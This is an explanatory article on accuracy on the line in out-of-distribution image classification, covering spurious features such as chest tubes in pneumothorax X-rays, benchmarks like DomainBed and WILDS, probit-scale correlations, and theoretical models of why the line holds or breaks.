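# Accuracy on the line and misspecified out-of-distribution benchmarks

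## Distribution shift, ordinary training and unstable features

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic model trained on other hospitals' scans, or an ecologist might run an animal classifier on pictures from newly installed cameras. Accuracy usually drops, sometimes badly. Many researchers try to build models that lose less accuracy, and they measure progress with benchmarks, which are shared datasets with fixed scoring rules. Oddly, models that do better on familiar data in these benchmarks tend to do better on unfamiliar data too, and ordinary training keeps pace with methods designed specifically for distribution shift. Researchers disagree about whether these results show a strength of the models or a flaw in the benchmarks.

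A model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is its accuracy on held-back examples from the same distribution as its training data. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on examples from a different distribution. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical case, in which a model was trained to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes, a task where guessing gets 50%. The model got 93.2% right on held-back images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

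A gap like that can mislead, because the new hospital's images might simply be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of densely packed wheat heads, which are difficult to pick out in a photograph wherever the training images came from. Where they had enough data, they therefore trained a comparison model partly on the test distribution and scored it on that distribution too. The simpler definition of ID accuracy is mostly adequate for ranking models, since every model is tested on the same hard images.

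A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera location or a drawing style. Domain generalisation means training on several domains to predict well on a domain never seen in training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses a formal version in which the developer has labelled examples from training domains 1 to *d* and no data from test domain *d* + 1, not even unlabelled inputs. The task is hopeless unless something stays the same between the training domains and the new one, and methods in this field differ mainly in what they assume stays the same.

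Ordinary training makes no special assumption of this kind. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it picks the model with the lowest average loss over the pooled training examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not include the domain each example came from.

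### The chest tube

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest tube (or chest drain) to let the air out. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) warns that the tube can be a prominent feature of the image. An X-ray taken after the tube is inserted then shows both the disease and a conspicuous marker of it. A model trained with ERM will use the tube to predict pneumothorax, because doing so lowers the average loss.

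Suppose the training hospital's positive images are mostly follow-ups of patients already under treatment, so the tube is an excellent predictor there. Another hospital then uses the model to screen people arriving in the emergency department. None of them has a tube yet, so a model that depends on tubes will miss collapsed lungs in the patients who need a diagnosis. The visible edge of the collapsed lung is a core feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same across the domains under consideration, in this case the two hospitals. The tube is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere.

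The phrase "across the domains under consideration" matters in that definition. If every hospital inserted tubes at the same rate and took its X-rays at the same stage of treatment, the tube would be a good predictor everywhere, even though it does not cause the disease.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and computed the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80%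 of the positive test cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

That comparison is between subgroups of one test set. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, added a change of institution. They trained models on CheXpert images from Stanford, then tested them on other CheXpert images and on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). With 24,000 training images, the mean AUCs, in percent, were as follows.

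| Collapsed lungs in the test set | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with a tube | 84.7 | 81.1 |
| Half with, half without | 81.0 | 74.4 |
| None with a tube | 76.7 | 65.5 |

The score fell by 3.6 points at the new institution when tubes were present and by 11.2 points when they were not. So the tube remained a fairly reliable cue across these two collections, and it raised the score at the new one. (None of the healthy comparison images had tubes, so a model that took every tube for a collapsed lung was not penalised for it.) The NIH figures vary by two to four points between training runs, and neither study edited the tubes out of the images, so part of the gap between treated and untreated cases may arise because untreated cases are harder to see. But the gap appears in both studies, with different models and different people labelling the tubes. Researchers still use the case. *Prevalence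 calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) tests its method on training data in which three quarters of the collapsed lungs come with a tube.

A small numerical model shows why ERM takes up such features so readily. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider a quantity X₁ that causes the target Y, and a quantity X₂ that Y causes in turn, much as a diagnosis leads to a tube:

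- X₁ is random noise with variance σ²
- Y is X₁ plus fresh noise with variance σ²
- X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1

The least-squares prediction of Y from both quantities gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 on the cause, X₁, and 0.91 on the consequence, X₂. On the training distribution, this rule has a mean squared error of 0.91, against 10 for a rule that uses X₁ alone. In a new domain where X₂ is always zero, like an emergency department where nobody has a tube, the error of the two-variable rule rises to about 18.3, while the error of the rule based on X₁ stays at 10.

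### Methods built for the problem

In the same example, the best weights for a model that uses both X₁ and X₂ change with σ², whereas the best weight for a model that uses only X₁ is 1 in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues based invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on that difference. IRM looks for an internal representation of the data for which the same final classifier is the best choice in every training domain.

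CORAL penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever group of training examples has the highest loss, whereas ERM minimises the average loss.

In the chest X-ray example, IRM should discard the tube if the training hospitals differ in how reliably a tube indicates a collapsed lung. CORAL should discourage its use if tubes are common at one hospital and rare at another. But CORAL would also discourage use of the lung's edge if one hospital merely treats more collapsed lungs than another. Arjovsky and colleagues make this objection to matching feature distributions in general, because the distribution of a sound feature can differ between domains. CORAL was also originally meant for a different problem, and *Deep CORAL* (2016), which brought the technique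 into deep networks, assumes that unlabelled data from the target domain are available.

The effect of group DRO depends almost entirely on how the groups are defined. If the groups are hospitals, and tubes are a good predictor of a collapsed lung at all of them, the training objective does not penalize using tubes. If the groups combine the label with the presence of a tube, patients with a collapsed lung and no tube form their own group, and a model that misses them incurs a high loss. Defining the groups this way requires labeling the tubes, which Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students do by eye.

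Worst-group accuracy is a stricter score than average accuracy because it measures accuracy only on the subgroup of the test data where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. ERM scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO, combined with a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly, raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%, with an average of 96.6%. A specialised method can therefore beat ERM by a wide margin, at least where the researchers know the spurious feature in advance, have labels for it, and score the model on cases where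 that feature misleads it.

### DomainBed and WILDS

Most published comparisons are less targeted than that and come from two suites, DomainBed and WILDS. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a 2026 benchmark study, still treats both as foundations of the field.

DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their paper, contains seven image-classification datasets, each with several domains. PACS, for instance, shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each dataset, DomainBed holds out one domain, trains on the others, measures accuracy on the held-out domain, and repeats this until every domain has been held out. A method's score on the dataset is its average accuracy over the held-out domains. One ERM score on PACS in the original paper, 85.7%, is the mean of 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on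 art paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. Methods are then ranked by their average score across the datasets.

WILDS, from Koh and colleagues, has ten datasets from practical applications, including satellite images, molecules, product reviews, computer code and the lymph-node images. Each dataset has one official split, which fixes which domains are used for training and which for the OOD test. The lymph-node data come from five hospitals, and the wildlife photographs come from 323 cameras. Each method again gets one headline figure per dataset, but the measure varies. For the lymph nodes, it is average accuracy. For a dataset of online comments, where the task is to detect toxic ones, it is accuracy on the group where accuracy is lowest, with groups defined by the demographic identities that a comment mentions.

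Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if models trained in the ordinary way performed much worse under the shift. This is a sensible filter for difficulty, but it does not select specifically for spurious features, because a model can also lose accuracy when a tissue stain is different or a forest is darker, even if no feature's relation to the label has changed.

### The puzzle

If models trained by ERM depend heavily on spurious features, two patterns should appear on the leaderboards. Some models will have reached higher ID accuracy by exploiting those features more fully, and at least sometimes they should do worse OOD, as the two-variable rule did once X₂ stopped tracking Y. Methods designed to discourage dependence on unstable features should also outperform ERM.

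Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, observe that ERM often has the highest OOD accuracy across many popular benchmarks. They also observe that OOD accuracy generally rises with ID accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. One exception to ERM's lead is the toxic-comments data in WILDS, where group DRO reached 70.0% accuracy on the worst group and ERM reached 56.0%. On the other nine datasets in the suite, none of the specialised methods that Koh and colleagues tried improved on ERM more than marginally, and several did much worse.

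Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that accuracy on the line is often taken to mean that features which help ID and hurt OOD are uncommon in practice. The chest X-ray results give reason to doubt this. At a new institution, one model had an AUC of 81.1% when every collapsed lung in the test came with a tube, but only 65.5% on untreated patients.

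## How the correlation is measured and how strong it is

Accuracy on the line was first observed in a study of overfitting. By 2018, researchers had spent nearly a decade comparing image classifiers on the same few test sets, and many suspected that repeated trial and error had fitted the classifiers to those particular images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested this by running existing classifiers on newly collected images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test for ImageNet, a far larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, and reported both experiments together.

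### New test sets for old benchmarks

The team copied the original procedures as closely as it could. The 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images came from the same pool as the old ones, with the same mix of keywords, and two graduate students on the team took the place of the original student labellers. For the new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images, the team collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and hired crowd workers through the same service to pick out the correct ones.

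If the copies were perfect and nobody had overfitted, accuracy would stay the same apart from sampling noise. Instead it fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the pattern looked wrong for overfitting. The newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had had the longest time to tune against the old images, and they generally lost less. The ranking barely changed either. AlexNet, an early deep network, came 64th on the old ImageNet test set and 64th on the new one. On each benchmark a straight line described the models well (accuracies in percent):

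$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad\qquad \text{ImageNet:}\quad a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

A one-point gain on the old CIFAR-10 test set therefore came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. As Recht and colleagues admit, this doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting, since some kinds might lower every model's accuracy by the same amount.

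They favored the explanation that the new images were slightly harder, and they had some evidence for it. They knew how often crowd workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class, so they could build three ImageNet test sets from the same pool that differed in how obvious the images were. In the set that best matched the original, workers had picked the average image 73% of the time, and the models scored 11.8 points lower than on the old test set. In the set with the most obvious images, that rate was 93%, and the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. On all three sets, the models' new accuracies plotted against their old ones fell close to a straight line, whether accuracy had gone down or up.

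### The probit scale

A straight line fit to raw percentages can't hold at every accuracy level. By the CIFAR-10 formula, a classifier with 43% accuracy on the old test set would get nothing right on the new one, and a classifier that guesses at random among the ten classes would score −56%. The ImageNet line is also too low at the low end. One method from before the era of deep networks scored 35.1% on the old test set and 24.1% on the new one, where the formula predicts 18.8%.

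Researchers therefore usually plot accuracies on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with the number *z* such that a standard normal variable falls below *z* with probability *a*:

$$z = \Phi^{-1}(a)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 15.9% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale goes to −∞ as accuracy approaches 0% and to +∞ as it approaches 100%, so every point on a line drawn on it corresponds to an accuracy between 0% and 100%.

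A printed table of the normal distribution is enough to convert an accuracy to a probit value by hand. For an accuracy of 93.5%, the nearest entries are Φ(1.51) = 0.9345 and Φ(1.52) = 0.9357, so the probit value is about 1.51. Three classifiers from the CIFAR-10 experiment convert as follows.

| Classifier | Old test set | New test set | Old, probit | New, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.06 | 0.62 |
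| ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Best network in the study | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.14 | 1.70 |

When accuracy is plotted in percentages, the slope is 12.1/7.9, or about 1.5, between the first two classifiers and 10.3/4.9, or about 2.1, between the last two, so the three points don't lie on a straight line. On the probit scale the slopes are 0.95 and 1.03, so the points are close to a straight line, given the sampling error in a test set of 2,000 images.

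Whether the better models are "more robust" here also depends on the units. The best network loses 2.9 percentage points, against 12.5 for random features, and Recht and colleagues read the steep slope as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy. But on the probit scale, all three classifiers fall by roughly 0.45. If one counts errors instead, the best network looks worse than random features, because its error rate nearly triples (from 1.6% to 4.5%) while theirs almost doubles.

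There is a simple model in which the probit scale is the natural choice, and Recht and colleagues sketched it as an illustration, with a warning not to take it as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a skill *s* and gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ). Averaging over the images gives

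$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(a) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

Accuracy on the probit scale is then a linear function of skill on any such test set, so the classifiers' probit accuracies on two such test sets lie exactly on a line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's probit accuracy drops by the same amount, much as it does for the three classifiers in the table.

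### From reproductions to other shifts

A careful reproduction is a very mild shift. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 existing ImageNet models under a wider range of 213 conditions. These included ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, poses and lighting, and two collections of video frames. They fitted their lines only to the 78 models trained without special attention to robustness, and they used the logit scale, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which behaves much like the probit.

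Taori and colleagues judged each fit by R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy across models that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means every model sits exactly on the line. R² was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 (the reproduction by Recht and colleagues), 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for the two sets of video frames. They think the 0.83 is low mainly because the categories in that video collection match ImageNet's poorly. Most models that used a robustness method also stayed near the lines.

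ImageNet-A, one of the test sets in the study, produced a sharp bend in the accuracy trend. It contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Models weaker than that network score close to chance on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, then tested how far the pattern extends beyond ImageNet. For each pair of distributions, their procedure runs as follows:

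1. Train many models on the first distribution, varying the architecture, the settings, the random seed and the amount of training data.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on a held-out test set from that distribution and on a test set from the second distribution.
3. Plot each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis, both on the probit scale.
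4. Fit a straight line through the points and compute R².

They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations. These are some of the results:

| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (the reproduction) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, different image source) | 0.991 | 949 |
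| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects (computer-rendered objects) | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife), pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

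The last two rows use the same wildlife photographs. The pretrained models were trained on ImageNet first, and they fall on a separate line.

Some of these scores are not overall accuracy. For the satellite images, the OOD score is accuracy in the world region where the model does worst, usually Africa. For the wildlife photographs, both the in-distribution and OOD scores are macro F1, which averages a score for each species so that rare species count as much as common ones. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, which makes their scores imprecise and may explain some of the scatter around the wildlife lines.

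The correlation is strong even without the probit scale. On both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction of CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues got an R² of 0.98 with plain percentages and 1.0, after rounding, with probits.

R² is still the usual measure. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), for example, applies it to models trained on tables of data instead of images. But a handful of very bad models can raise R², because any rising line will then account for most of the variation. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a related problem, comparing models' accuracies with scores meant to predict them. R² was 0.912, but the rank correlation, which measures only whether the two orderings match, was 0.475. R² also has no sign, so a steeply falling line can have as high an R² as a rising one.

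Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 collection ranges from simple methods on raw pixels to modern networks, and this spread raises R². They also propose a stricter standard that doesn't depend on the spread of the models. For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, they conjecture that any model trained by ERM on the original data has an OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the value on the line. They describe their experiments as evidence for this, not proof.

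### What leaves a model on the line

Miller and colleagues also varied the training settings separately. On CIFAR-10 they used a linear classifier on raw pixels, a random-features model and a ResNet, to cover low, medium and high accuracy. They varied the ResNet's depth from 18 to 101 layers and its learning rate by a factor of a million, and tested it after each of 350 passes through the training data. They also retrained the models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

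These variations moved models far along the line but hardly off it. On CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.99 for each kind of variation. On the satellite images, it was above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region. So if a half-trained network and a fully trained simpler method have the same ID accuracy, they should have roughly the same OOD accuracy. I wouldn't have guessed this, given how differently the two methods work.

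The line is still only an empirical regularity, and a classifier can be constructed that breaks it. If the best network in the CIFAR-10 table answered at random half the time, its accuracy would fall to 54.2% on the old test set and 52.8% on the new one. A probit drop of 0.45 would put a classifier with 54.2% on the old test set at about 37% on the new one, so this model would sit far above the line. The regularity concerns the models that people actually train, and Miller and colleagues knew of no useful model trained only on the original data that deviated from it by much on these shifts.

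### Where the correlation weakens

The clearest exception is Camelyon17-WILDS, the lymph-node images from five hospitals. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Across all the models, R² was 0.40.

Miller and colleagues found that randomness in training did not fully explain the weak correlation, since averaging each model over ten runs left R² at 0.39. Randomly changing colours during training to mimic staining differences between hospitals raised R² to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging over runs. But all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so nobody knows whether less accurate models would follow the same line. Stopping training when ID validation accuracy was highest raised the averaged R² from 0.39 to 0.77, though the team left the reason open.

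Another possible cause is the test set itself. Its 85,054 image patches come from only ten slides at one hospital, so they are far from being 85,054 independent samples. To test whether this could matter, the team built artificial CIFAR test sets of 10,000 images from altered copies of a smaller set of originals. The fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and much better with hundreds. Repetition in the training data weakened the fit far less.

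How ID accuracy is measured can also weaken the correlation. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and the first version of iWildCam-WILDS split frames from the same burst between the training set and the ID test set. Models could then score well on the ID test by recognising near-copies of training images. Pretrained models clustered at high ID scores while their OOD scores varied widely. The second version separates the training and ID test sets by date, and the correlation is far clearer, even though both versions measure OOD performance in the same way.

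The strength of the correlation varies across artificial corruptions. CIFAR-10-C applies 19 of them to the CIFAR-10 test images. Fog, snow, brightness and five others give an R² of at least 0.94, but Gaussian noise gives only 0.44. The correlation tends to be stronger on ImageNet under the same corruptions, and Miller and colleagues don't explain the difference.

More recent evidence covers many more datasets, though it bears on the line only indirectly. Yu and colleagues assembled 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets to compare ways of predicting OOD accuracy without labels. One of the ten methods builds on a relative of accuracy on the line. It uses how often models agree with one another, which one can measure on unlabelled images, to estimate how accurate they are. The rank correlation between its predictions and the true accuracies was as follows on some of the datasets:

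| OOD dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.850 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.508 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.473 |
| CheXpert, worst group | −0.530 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | −0.637 |

The method does well on ImageNet-V2 and the satellite images and badly on Camelyon17, which fits the 2021 results. A low figure doesn't prove that the accuracies fail to form a line, because the problem may lie in the step from agreement to accuracy. Still, the poor results on Waterbirds and CheXpert matter because both involve a kind of shift that the earlier experiments didn't include. Their test data is a subgroup chosen because a feature that is useful in training may mislead the model there.

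### Why older theory did not predict a line

Theorists had studied the relation between the two accuracies well before anyone plotted it. As Miller and colleagues describe this work, which goes back to 2006, its typical result is a bound on the gap:

$$|\,\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)\,| \le d(D, D')$$

Here *D* and *D′* are the two distributions, *f* is the model, and *d* is some measure of the distance between the distributions. The two accuracies must be close if the distance is small, but the OOD accuracy could be almost anything if it is large.

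On CIFAR-10, some models lost about 15 points on the new test set, so a bound that holds for all of them needs a distance of at least 0.15. For the ResNet with 93.5% on the old images, the bound then allows any accuracy from 78.5% to 100% on the new ones. Two models with identical ID accuracy could differ by 20 points on the new images without violating it. The measured accuracies lie in a thin strip within the permitted region, which the bound does not imply. A bound of this form makes OOD accuracy highly predictable only when it forces ID and OOD accuracy to be nearly equal, but on CIFAR-10 OOD accuracy is highly predictable even though the two clearly differ.

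### Predictable, equal and robust

The experiments support the claim that OOD accuracy is predictable from ID accuracy for many shifts, with the exceptions above. This doesn't mean that OOD accuracy is as high as ID accuracy, or that the model is robust. Where the correlation holds, a developer who can't obtain labelled data from the new distribution can pick the model with the best ID accuracy and expect it to be at or near the top on the new data as well.

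Accuracy can be strongly correlated across two test sets and still be lower on one of them. CIFAR-10.1 has an R² of 0.995, but a standard ResNet scores 8 to 9 points lower there than on CIFAR-10. Similar accuracy on both sets also shows little about a model, because it can come from easy test images. On the ImageNet test set with the most obvious photographs, the models scored about as well as on the original, but the same models lost almost 12 points on the closest reproduction.

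Robustness is the hardest of the three to define. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but they call the first more robust because it loses 5 points instead of 14. To separate robustness from accuracy, they measure how far a model lies above the line, which they call effective robustness. A model on the line has no effective robustness, however high its OOD accuracy.

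In a check by Recht and colleagues, the new CIFAR-10 images that gave the models the most trouble were not significantly harder for humans. The models' drop in accuracy on the new images is predictable, but people mostly avoid it.

You also can't tell from a high R² which features the models use. If the chest tube is a good predictor at both hospitals, models that rely on it more could score higher at both, and the points on the plot would fall close to a rising line.

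## Why the line arises and what breaks it

Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty produces a straight line only because it gives each classifier a single skill number that applies to both test sets, which assumes most of what needs explaining. Miller and colleagues point out that it's also unclear what an image's "difficulty" corresponds to in real data. They instead model the data, and the line follows for a whole family of classifiers.

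### Two Gaussian classes

The model has two equally common classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. An input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. In the training distribution, positive examples scatter around a centre μ and negative examples around −μ, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The shift changes the centre and the noise:

$$\mu' = \alpha\,\mu + \beta\,\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\,\sigma$$

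Here α rescales the gap between the classes and γ rescales the noise. Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β sets how far the centres move along it. For example, a new scanner might produce images with less contrast (α below 1), more grain (γ above 1) and some arbitrary new difference between sick and healthy patients (βΔ).

A linear classifier has a list of weights θ and predicts the positive class when θᵀ*x* is above zero. For a positive example, θᵀ*x* is normal with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, and the negative class is the mirror image. So the ID accuracy is

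$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\|\theta\|\,\sigma}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is just the classifier's signal-to-noise ratio. Putting μ′ and σ′ in place of μ and σ gives the OOD accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

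The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. The second depends on how far the classifier's weights happen to point along Δ. Theorem 1 in *Accuracy on the Line* puts a limit on it. If Δ is independent of θ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

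The left side is the classifier's vertical distance from the line. The factor β/(γσ) is the size of the random movement divided by the new noise level. The square root shrinks as 1/√*d* because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand.

Miller and colleagues simulated the model with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ ≈ 0.032 and *d* = 100,000. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy is at 1.645 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.151, or an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%. With δ = 0.05 the bound is 0.136, so the OOD accuracy should lie between 84.5% and 90.1%, and a typical miss is only about one point. In 1,000 dimensions, with the other values unchanged, the bound would be ten times as large and would allow anything from 42% to 99%. Adding classifiers loosens the bound much less. In the original setting, it rises from 0.136 to only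 0.23 when it has to cover 1,000 classifiers at once.

In the simulation, logistic and ridge regression models fell along the predicted line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests did too, although they aren't linear and the theorem doesn't cover them.

The fit to real data is looser. The theorem's line passes through the origin, so every classifier should keep the same fraction of its probit accuracy under the shift. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested, the random-features method kept 0.58 and the best network kept 0.79. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the theorem has two, so this difference doesn't refute the theorem, but one can't read α/γ directly off a real plot.

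### A shift that doesn't know the classifier

This model does not separate core features from spurious ones, so a chest tube that predicts a collapsed lung is just part of μ. As long as the tube's usefulness shrinks at the new hospital by the same factor α as that of every other feature, classifiers that depend on it will fall on the same line as the others.

The result depends on Δ being independent of θ. To show how badly the line can fail otherwise, Miller and colleagues took one trained classifier from their simulation and replaced the random Δ, which had length 1, with a vector of length only 0.03 pointing directly against that classifier's weights. The second term in the formula for OOD accuracy then becomes −0.47, and a classifier with 95% ID accuracy would drop to 75% instead of 87.5%.

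The practical version of this is adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to cause a mistake. Miller and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 networks that, with special training, get about 91% accuracy on clean images and 65% under a standard attack. Ordinary networks get 0 to 10% under the same attack, however accurate they are on clean images.

But no attacker is necessary. If the tube's relation to the label reverses at the next hospital, the class centres move against the positive weight that training gave it, and they do so for every classifier that learned to use the tube. For a reversal along a single feature *s*, the second term becomes

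$$-\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta_s}{\|\theta\|}$$

which no longer shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The larger the share of the weights on the tube, the further the classifier falls below the line. If classifiers with higher ID accuracy also depend on the tube more, the trend can flatten or turn downwards. Theoretical work in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* also links a missing positive line to non-causal correlations that reverse, or weaken enough, out of distribution.

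The theorem assumes that the shift doesn't tend to fall on the features that the classifiers use, so it doesn't show whether spurious features are harmless in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks show the line because their test sets lack harmful shifts in the features that classifiers use.

Extra training data can break the independence in the other direction. Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution, whose centres shared the random movement βΔ, to the training set of their simulated classifiers. OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell, and the classifiers trained with each amount of extra data roughly followed a separate line.

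### Noise of the wrong shape

The model also assumes equal noise in every coordinate. Miller and colleagues simulated a case that violates this assumption, using 500 coordinates, ten with variance 0.005 and the rest with variance 0.5. The shift only added noise, for instance with variance 0.125 in every coordinate. That multiplies the variance of each of the ten quieter coordinates by 26 and the variance of each of the others by only 1.25.

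Suppose two classifiers both have 95% ID accuracy, but one uses only the quiet coordinates and the other only the loud ones. Dividing their probit accuracies by √26 and √1.25, respectively, gives OOD accuracies of about 63% and 93%. No single line relates ID to OOD accuracy for both, even though the shift is unrelated to the labels. A penalty on the sum of squared weights helps because it discourages heavy reliance on a few quiet coordinates. If the shift multiplied all the variances by the same factor, a single line would fit again.

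This yields a prediction testable on photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so photographs differ much more in their broad areas of light and dark than in fine grain. Isotropic Gaussian noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere, adds the same variance to both. Miller and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 models on images with isotropic noise and on images with noise of similar strength whose covariance matched that of CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with matched noise.

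This is good evidence because changing one property of the shift, chosen on the basis of the theory, largely restored the line. But the experiment covers only one dataset and one kind of corruption, and matching the covariance also changes what the noise looks like, so another property of the noise could be responsible.

### Classifiers that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images wrong, and assume nothing about the shape of the data. On ImageNet, two classifiers are both right or both wrong on an image about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if their mistakes were independent.

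Their first condition is that a more accurate classifier correctly classifies nearly everything that a less accurate one does. They checked this on 66 ImageNet models. For every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of the images, and for 76% of pairs this happened on less than 5%. If mistakes were independent, this would happen on 12% of the images for a model with 60% accuracy and one with 80%.

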